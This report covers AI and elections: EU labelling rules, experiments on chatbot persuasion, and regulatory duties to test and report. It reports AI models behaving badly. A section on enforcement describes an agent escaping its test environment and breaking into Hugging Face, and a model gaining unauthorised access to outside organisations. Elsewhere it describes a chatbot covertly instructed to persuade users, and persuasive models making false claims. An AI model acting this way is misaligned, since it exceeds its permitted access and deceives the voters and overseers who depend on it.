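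Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers whose systems were already on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks. That period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

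The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that is made or altered by AI, resembles an existing person, thing, place or event, and would wrongly be taken by somebody to be genuine or true. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic voter would count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

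The Commission calls the assessment of false appearance "objective" and does not require intent to deceive. An honest broadcaster's reconstruction can therefore be a deepfake. Disinformation is a different category, which can include things that are not deepfakes, such as a forged leaflet. The deployer still has to judge who is likely to see the content and what they expect. If the audience is likely to include children or people who know little about AI, it may be enough that the content would mislead them.

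A lighter rule applies to satire that is evident to the audience. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The ordinary labelling rule applies to works that both inform and entertain.

Text on public matters needs no label if somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. A reviewer has to check the facts, not just the spelling. A propaganda site could claim this exemption, but a reviewer who knowingly left in false claims would hardly have met the review condition.

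Several gaps in the labelling duty particularly affect political content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. An unpaid supporter could therefore post a fake video of a candidate without breaking Article 50, though other laws might apply. If the supporter were acting for a party, the party would have to label it. Social networks that only carry other people's content are not deployers, so they have no duty to label it either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and the largest also have duties under the Digital Services Act.

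The law formally covers foreign operators if they expect people in the EU to see their content, but somebody running a covert operation will not label it. Visible labels therefore mostly identify AI use by organisations that are willing to obey. The machine-readable mark is more promising against deceivers because the provider adds it without the user's cooperation. Open-source systems are not exempt, but a model on its own is not a system under Article 50, and a determined user can run a model without a watermark.

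The earlier case of the wrong polling date shows how little the labelling rule may cover. The chatbot gave its answer to one voter, so it was not a published text. The voter posted a picture of it in a personal capacity, and the campaign worker who spread it had never used the chatbot. Probably no one had to label the answer. The provider did have to mark the chatbot's text, but a sentence confirming that the election is on Thursday is too short to carry a reliable watermark.

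### The code on marking AI-generated content

A voluntary code sets out how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. The code is separate from the one for general-purpose models and has one section for providers and another for deployers. According to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, signatories of the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

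The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so signing it is a convenient way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in other ways and may get more requests for information. But signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the preamble to the July amendment. Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission could impose common rules if it found a code inadequate.

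The European Commission gives six examples of organisations that signed the deployers' section, including Lufthansa, Lenovo and Getty Images. None of the six is a political party or campaign group, so they offer little reassurance about election material.

A mark is useful to voters only if they or the services they use can read it. Reinisch (2026) says in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta has released a research demo that helps people tell whether an image came from Meta AI. But someone who finds a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which company's tool to try.

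### Hard cases for the definition

According to a US indictment, Russian military intelligence officers posed as a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 to release stolen Democratic Party documents in 2016. Suppose that every document in a similar leak is genuine, but AI writes the hacker's posts and his replies to journalists. The leak is still disinformation about its source, because the story about who released the documents and why is false.

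Because of this distinction, a social network can remove the invented hacker's account without deciding that the documents are false, and a newspaper can report the documents along with the evidence about who released them. If the leakers add one forged letter to 1,000 real ones, the contents become disinformation too, and the real letters make the forgery more believable.

A clerk who leaks documents under a false name to keep her job also conceals who she is, but if she truthfully describes herself as an insider, readers still know roughly what kind of source they have. The intelligence officers misrepresented their motives, which readers would want to take into account. A rule against all false names would treat the two cases the same way.

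The other difficult case is a false claim that its sender believes. Suppose somebody makes and posts a fake recording of a candidate promising to close a hospital, and 10,000 residents share it in good faith. The maker is spreading disinformation and the residents are spreading misinformation, although the recording is the same. A researcher would count one deceptive person but 10,001 posts of the recording. Both counts are correct, but only the number of posts indicates how widely the recording spread.

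Someone who sincerely believes a claim can still deceive people about other things. An activist may honestly believe that officials rigged an election and have a model write 500 posts by invented voters who say they saw it happen. He is deceiving readers about how many people saw it. The posts would be deceptive even if the election had been rigged, because the witnesses are invented.

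## How far AI persuasion and false content change opinions and votes

A fake recording changes an election result only if voters hear it, some of them believe it, and enough of those vote differently or stay at home to change who wins. There is less evidence about the later steps. Researchers can count AI-made adverts and the money spent on them, but not how many voters paid attention. Experiments can measure fairly precisely how a chatbot changes people's stated opinions. There is much less evidence about what people do afterwards, and nobody has shown that AI content decided an election.

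Most of the good experiments test chatbots that argue openly for a position, not fake photographs or invented witnesses, so they are better evidence about persuasion than about deception. However, persuasive chatbots often get their facts wrong.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 people each talk to one of 19 models. The model was instructed to persuade the person of one of 707 political positions. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of information.

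Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. Perhaps a model that has to keep making factual claims runs out of accurate ones. But in later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were also bad at telling them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A chatbot can therefore mislead voters by hallucinating, even if nobody asked it to lie.

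Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to a short conversation with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Those conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions*. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

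These models also relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it false. In all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Checking each claim would not fully solve the problem, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

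Campaign adverts are a useful comparison for AI persuasion because campaigns already spend heavily on them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 participants that chatbots outperformed standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested. But voters have to give a chatbot several minutes of attention, while they can see an advert without choosing to. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

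### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with unusually persuasive people, including debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

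| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool did not significantly improve their results.

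The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. So the experiments aren't evidence that AI has an irresistible technique. The comparison might also look different face to face, where the AI couldn't send 300 words at a time and canvassers could use skills that don't work in text.

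In another of the experiments, which measured an action, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three to one. (Import AI (2026) quotes the June version of the paper, which put the ratio at nearly three to one.) Giving away part of a small bonus straight after the conversation is real behaviour, but it is much easier than going out to vote weeks later.

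Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A conversation in the last week before an election would therefore help a campaign far more than the same conversation months earlier.

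### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

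The first group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the same policy.

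Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% range −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The 1-point shift is compatible with no effect.

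Much of the difference is due to exposure. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. Exposure was this low even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen after five weeks, when only a third of users had encountered the subject.

But exposure doesn't fully explain why the covert effect was smaller. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had received the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A few sentences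 in an answer about something else may be a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may account for some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and that of the covert ones up to eight weeks later. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. This comparison is not randomised, so people with recent openings may differ in other ways.

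Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that the service was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, however, so a company might not see the commercial damage quickly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe similar penalties for campaigns in the US and the UK, both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

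The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could change many people's politics unnoticed by adding a line to a chatbot's instructions. Basic income was probably an easier issue for persuasion than most, since few Americans have firm views on it. But the experiment tested only a restrained instruction on that one issue, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to persuade or steer it towards partisan sources. The experiment provides no evidence about the effects of fake videos or of asking a chatbot whom to vote for.

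The smaller effect could still matter if it reached many more people. In a hypothetical state with 1,000,000 voters, if 300,000 used a covertly persuasive chatbot that changed 1% of their votes, it would change 3,000 votes. If 10,000 had an openly persuasive conversation that changed 21% of theirs, it would change 2,100. Either number could decide a very close race, but not an ordinary one. The data are also consistent with the covert chatbot changing no votes, however many people use it.

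### Elections in 2024 and 2025

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Many people had expected AI fakes to disrupt that year's elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* examined every use of AI in a database that the magazine *WIRED* compiled during the 2024 elections. Half of those uses involved no attempt to deceive, and people could have made much of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

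The fakes that spread in the US often supported a story that people were already telling. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes how Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, and how AI images of the supposed abuse then spread widely online. The images may have made the claim more vivid or kept it circulating longer, but their effect is hard to separate from that of two candidates repeating it on television.

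These findings depend on what journalists and researchers happened to notice. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says that only glimpses of campaigns' use of AI are available. A database of public examples will mostly miss messages in private groups and calls to individual voters. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. A researcher would need to compare the list of numbers called with the public record of who voted to find out how many stayed at home.

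In 2025 candidates used AI more openly. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reports that Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, briefly posted a deepfake advert with racist stereotypes about his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, who went on to win. In Virginia, a candidate debated an AI version of his opponent after she refused to debate him. In Utah, somebody posted an AI image of fake election results before the polls closed. Fake results could do more harm than an insulting advert, because voters who think the race is over may not vote. There is no estimate of how many people believed the Utah image.

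### The US midterms of November 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns spent large sums on AI adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such adverts by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 by early September, with spending of just under $80 million, and Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported more than 200 by late October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final total, and groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of the adverts. The equivalent spending in 2024 was about $50,000, according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

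The project looks for adverts that news reports mention, that carry an AI disclaimer or that contain visible signs of AI, and it warns that its totals miss some. It also counts any advert that campaigns made or enhanced with AI, including honest ones, so the $187 million isn't an estimate of spending on false content.

More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Labels might not have made the adverts less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinions by almost ten points, whether or not they were labelled as AI-written. But those messages contained arguments, which can be equally good whoever wrote them. A label on a deepfake gives viewers a more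 important fact, that the candidate never appeared in the footage, so it could still prevent a false belief.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, draws the conclusion in the title. That conclusion is reasonable, because the party that ran most of the adverts did badly, but the election result doesn't measure the adverts' effect. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less, because he used them against his opponent, including in an advert with the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI." A researcher could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly choosing which areas see an advert and then comparing the votes.

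Foreign operations are even harder to assess. OpenAI said in October that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fake news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets published some of them. Publication alone does not show that readers believed the stories or voted differently.

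Some uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not be public yet. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) cites Trump's 2016 campaign as a precedent. Its heavy use of digital advertising and social media data became widely known only afterwards, though this didn't mean that the data had won him the election. Researchers know a good deal about television and online adverts in the midterms, but little about automated text conversations with individual voters, the use most like the successful experiments.

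### The liar's dividend

A dishonest politician can benefit from AI fakes without making any, by dismissing real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was an AI fake. Many journalists had been there. Such a claim is more useful when the only evidence is one recording from an anonymous source.

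*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw the politician claim that the story was false. These denials increased support for the politician compared with saying nothing or apologising. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

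The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date, because the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, when most people had good reason to believe what they saw. Repeating the experiments now would be straightforward and would show whether video still gives the same protection.

A politician's denial is only weak evidence that a recording is fake, because guilty politicians deny things too. Suppose that innocent politicians always deny a recording and guilty ones deny it 80% of the time. A voter who thought there was a 1% chance that the recording was fake should raise that to about 1.2%. If she started at 33%, she should raise it to about 38%. In both cases, most of her doubt comes from how common she thinks fakes are. More fakes, or more news stories about fakes, could therefore help politicians who lie about real recordings, even if nobody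 believes any particular fake.

There is some evidence that fakes create doubt more readily than false belief. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people in the UK a fake video of Barack Obama. More were unsure about it than were deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024) raises a similar worry, that some people will give up trying to work out what is true. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, considers distrust of real evidence a serious danger and thinks a fake can leave an emotional impression on people who know it is fake. These opinions are plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the public's distrust is due to AI.

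Chatbots are not yet a dependable remedy for false content. In tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But Ahmed reports that most of them could not identify AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a damaging recording is real may get a wrong answer that helps whoever is lying about it.

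### Are the fears overblown?

Sceptics point out that false content was already easy to make by cropping a photograph, mislabelling an old video or inventing a story. Getting people to pay attention is harder, and the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that generative AI makes false content easier to produce but not to distribute. A hundredfold increase in false articles doesn't give people more time to read them. Those who do seek out false political stories may already agree with them. Voters also hear from the other side, and many have a party loyalty that an advert is unlikely to change.

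The election record so far fits this view. AI content became far more common between 2024 and 2026 without a measured effect on an election result. The experiment by Velez and colleagues also supports it, finding little persuasion once researchers stopped arranging the conversations. Political subjects are rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

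People who are more worried accept much of this but expect distribution to become cheaper as well. The influence service that used Claude, for example, had the model choose which posts its fake accounts should comment on, which is part of distribution. An automated account can also start a conversation without waiting for a voter to ask about politics. Such accounts wouldn't need to be more persuasive than a good canvasser, since one operator could run thousands of them at once. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience. If more voters ask chatbots for advice, the rare conversations in which AI is most persuasive will become common.

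In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Their estimates distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and include the cost of getting people to take part. They also found that ordinary methods are much easier to expand. Models have improved since, so chatbots may now be cheaper per voter, but campaigns still face the harder problem of finding a million people willing to talk to one.

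The sceptics explain elections so far better, at least for public fakes and adverts. Their forecast is weaker, because it depends on voters continuing to ignore political conversations with AI, and because the studies so far could easily miss a slow loss of trust. A large field experiment would test the forecast better than another survey. A campaign or research group could have an AI start text conversations with randomly selected voters who had not signed up for a study, then count how many replied and how many voted. Public records show who voted but not whom they voted for, so researchers would still need a survey to measure the effect on vote choice.

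## Duties to test, report and correct

Listing a risk does not require anyone to address it. The strictest duties fall on the few companies that offer the most advanced models in the European Union. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on another company's model has far fewer duties. In the United States, most guidance on testing is voluntary.

### Tests before release in the EU

The AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. Companies can meet this duty by following the Code of Practice, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also demonstrate compliance by other means.

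The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a company to go through the usual management cycle for systemic risks before it puts a model on the market. The tests that support its decision need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible in the test setting. The code's examples include using large enough samples and keeping the test questions out of the training data. Sample size matters a great deal when a company compares two versions of a model. Suppose the old version gives up 15% of its correct answers under pressure and the new one 17%. With 1,000 questions each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the new version could easily be no worse. With 10,000 questions each, the interval is about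 1 to 3 points, and the company can be fairly sure that the new version is worse.

External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behavior outside the test. A sycophancy test run through the API would have trouble meeting this standard if the public uses an app, since Klem and Peters found large differences between the two. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having an independent group repeat the test, or by giving the test materials to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

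The testers also have to get as much out of the model as a determined misuser would, so they should match the skill and tools of likely misusers and, where appropriate, have a version with the fewest safeguards. For harmful manipulation, recording that the finished chatbot refused to write propaganda isn't enough. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It normally requires independent outside evaluators, though a company can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

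These standards are demanding, but they apply only to tests of systemic risks that the company has identified. Every signatory has to assess harmful manipulation. A company that decides hallucination or sycophancy is not a systemic risk in its model does not have to test for it to these standards. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods which make models more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate, so a company that tests for manipulation has a good reason to count false claims at the same time.

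The company also sets its own limits. For each of the four specified risks, it has to define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It then has to explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. The code gives no common figure for these limits, so two companies could get the same result on a persuasion test and reach opposite decisions.

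### Monitoring and updates

The duties continue after release. Samwald and colleagues list ways to monitor a model, such as collecting user feedback, watching social media for patterns of use and supporting independent research. A company that runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model inside that product. It also has to give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

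User feedback is a poor way to find sycophancy, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. A company that relied on complaints would hear more from users the chatbot contradicted than from users it wrongly reassured.

If a company makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Changes to a model's propensities count as well as changes to its capabilities, so an update that makes a model much more flattering could require a new assessment. But a company that never treated sycophancy as part of a systemic risk could argue that its reasons still hold.

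The code's duties also apply only to the model's provider, not to the pharmacy chain, although the chain may be the first to learn that its chatbot is giving customers wrong doses. Under the code, providers should tell such businesses how to report serious incidents, but this helps only if the business notices one.

### Which harms a company has to report

When a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must send a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

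| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

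A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. If the company learns from a lawsuit on 1 March that its chatbot may have contributed to a user's psychosis, the first report is due by 16 March. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

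Widespread false belief is not on the list. If a chatbot gave 100,000 people the wrong polling date, that alone would not require a report, whereas serious harm to one person's mental health would. Lawyers could argue that the error falls under fundamental rights, since EU law protects the right to vote in European and local elections. They would still have to show that somebody had breached a duty, not just that voters were misinformed.

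Leaving false belief out is defensible because nobody could say exactly when a false belief, unlike a death, happened on a large enough scale to start a 15-day reporting period. A narrower trigger would be workable, such as a confirmed error about voting procedures that a chatbot gave to more than a set number of people during an election. The drafters already went beyond the AI Act's definition of a serious incident by including cybersecurity breaches, which that definition doesn't mention.

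The mental-health trigger has a different weakness. The company that holds the conversation doesn't know the diagnosis, and the doctor usually hasn't seen the conversation. Many reports will probably begin with a journalist or lawyer who has both.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, accessing a model to test it, and ordering a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fines are the same as under Article 50, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

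The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes a new regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how companies must give access for an evaluation and how they can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

According to its help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers where these aren't sufficient. It soon used those powers, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques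 de sécurité*.

The first real test of the EU AI Act concerns hacking. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That argument wouldn't help a company whose public chatbot misinforms people, because the chatbot is already on the market.

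Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. The requests are not findings of a breach, and their reported subjects are security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use. They could turn up information about hallucination or sycophancy, but neither seems to have prompted them, so nobody yet knows how the AI Office would treat a company that had barely tested for either.

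Checking the answers will be difficult. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, but the difference is large. Uuk summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

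The Act separately bans some AI systems that manipulate people harmfully, however advanced the underlying model is. An ordinary wrong answer is well outside this ban, and a flattering chatbot would probably be covered only in an extreme case. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles such cases when the same company provides both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other products, which would include the pharmacy chain's chatbot.

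### Election risks on large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess the risks they pose to elections at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to critically affect those risks. They must take reasonable measures against the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

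The Commission applied the Digital Services Act to chatbots more than two years before it could enforce the AI Act against their makers. In March 2024 it asked several large services, including Microsoft's search engine Bing, how they were handling the risks of generative AI. In May, less than a month before the European elections, it sent Bing a binding demand for internal documents and data missing from Microsoft's earlier answer. The Commission said it suspected that Bing might have breached the Digital Services Act through hallucinations, the spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

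The Commission had expressed a suspicion and requested evidence, but had not made a decision. Still, the duty covers this harm more directly than anything in the AI code's incident list. The Commission could ask about false answers to voters without first showing that the risk was specific to the most capable models or that anyone had been seriously injured.

### What NIST suggests

NIST's profile for generative AI suggests actions to address the risks it lists. For confabulation, organisations should check the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during monitoring, and avoid drawing broad conclusions about the system from narrow or anecdotal tests. For information integrity, they should fact-check information, particularly when it comes from several or unknown sources, and test whether people could mistake synthetic content for human work.

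This advice is useful to the pharmacy chain, which could sample 200 answers a month, check each dose and citation against the official leaflets, and record who checked them. But the profile sets no sample size or maximum error rate, and no regulator will fine a company merely for ignoring it. The actions become binding only if something else requires them, such as a supplier's contract.

NIST's more recent work is about measurement. In 2026 it published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Using data that developers have never seen would solve one problem with public benchmarks, whose questions can end up in a model's training text. But it wouldn't show how a model behaves in a particular company's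 product.

### Allegations, settlements and rulings in the US

In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to leading AI companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and public procedures for reporting incidents, and warned that harmful outputs might already break state law. Such a letter can put pressure on a company, but it doesn't create a new duty or establish whether a particular chatbot broke the law.

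The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is also at an early stage. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, which the agency might use to bring a case. The agency might also close the inquiry without bringing one.

In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a company that sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure it used in advertising. The settlement didn't set a maximum hallucination rate, and the same terms would not require a company that advertises no rate to measure one.

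At least one American court has ruled on a hallucination itself. ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown any damage. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although ISO/IEC rank such warnings last among the ways to reduce a risk. The result might have been different if the journalist had published the story.

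A business that uses a chatbot may face more legal risk than the company that built the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but the pharmacy chain would be unwise to rely on the same argument.

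New state laws mostly cover companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people injured by a violation sue. New York also requires operators to respond to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users during long conversations that they are not talking to a person. Neither law limits how often a chatbot may agree with a user. California's law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so the pharmacy's chatbot would be exempt.

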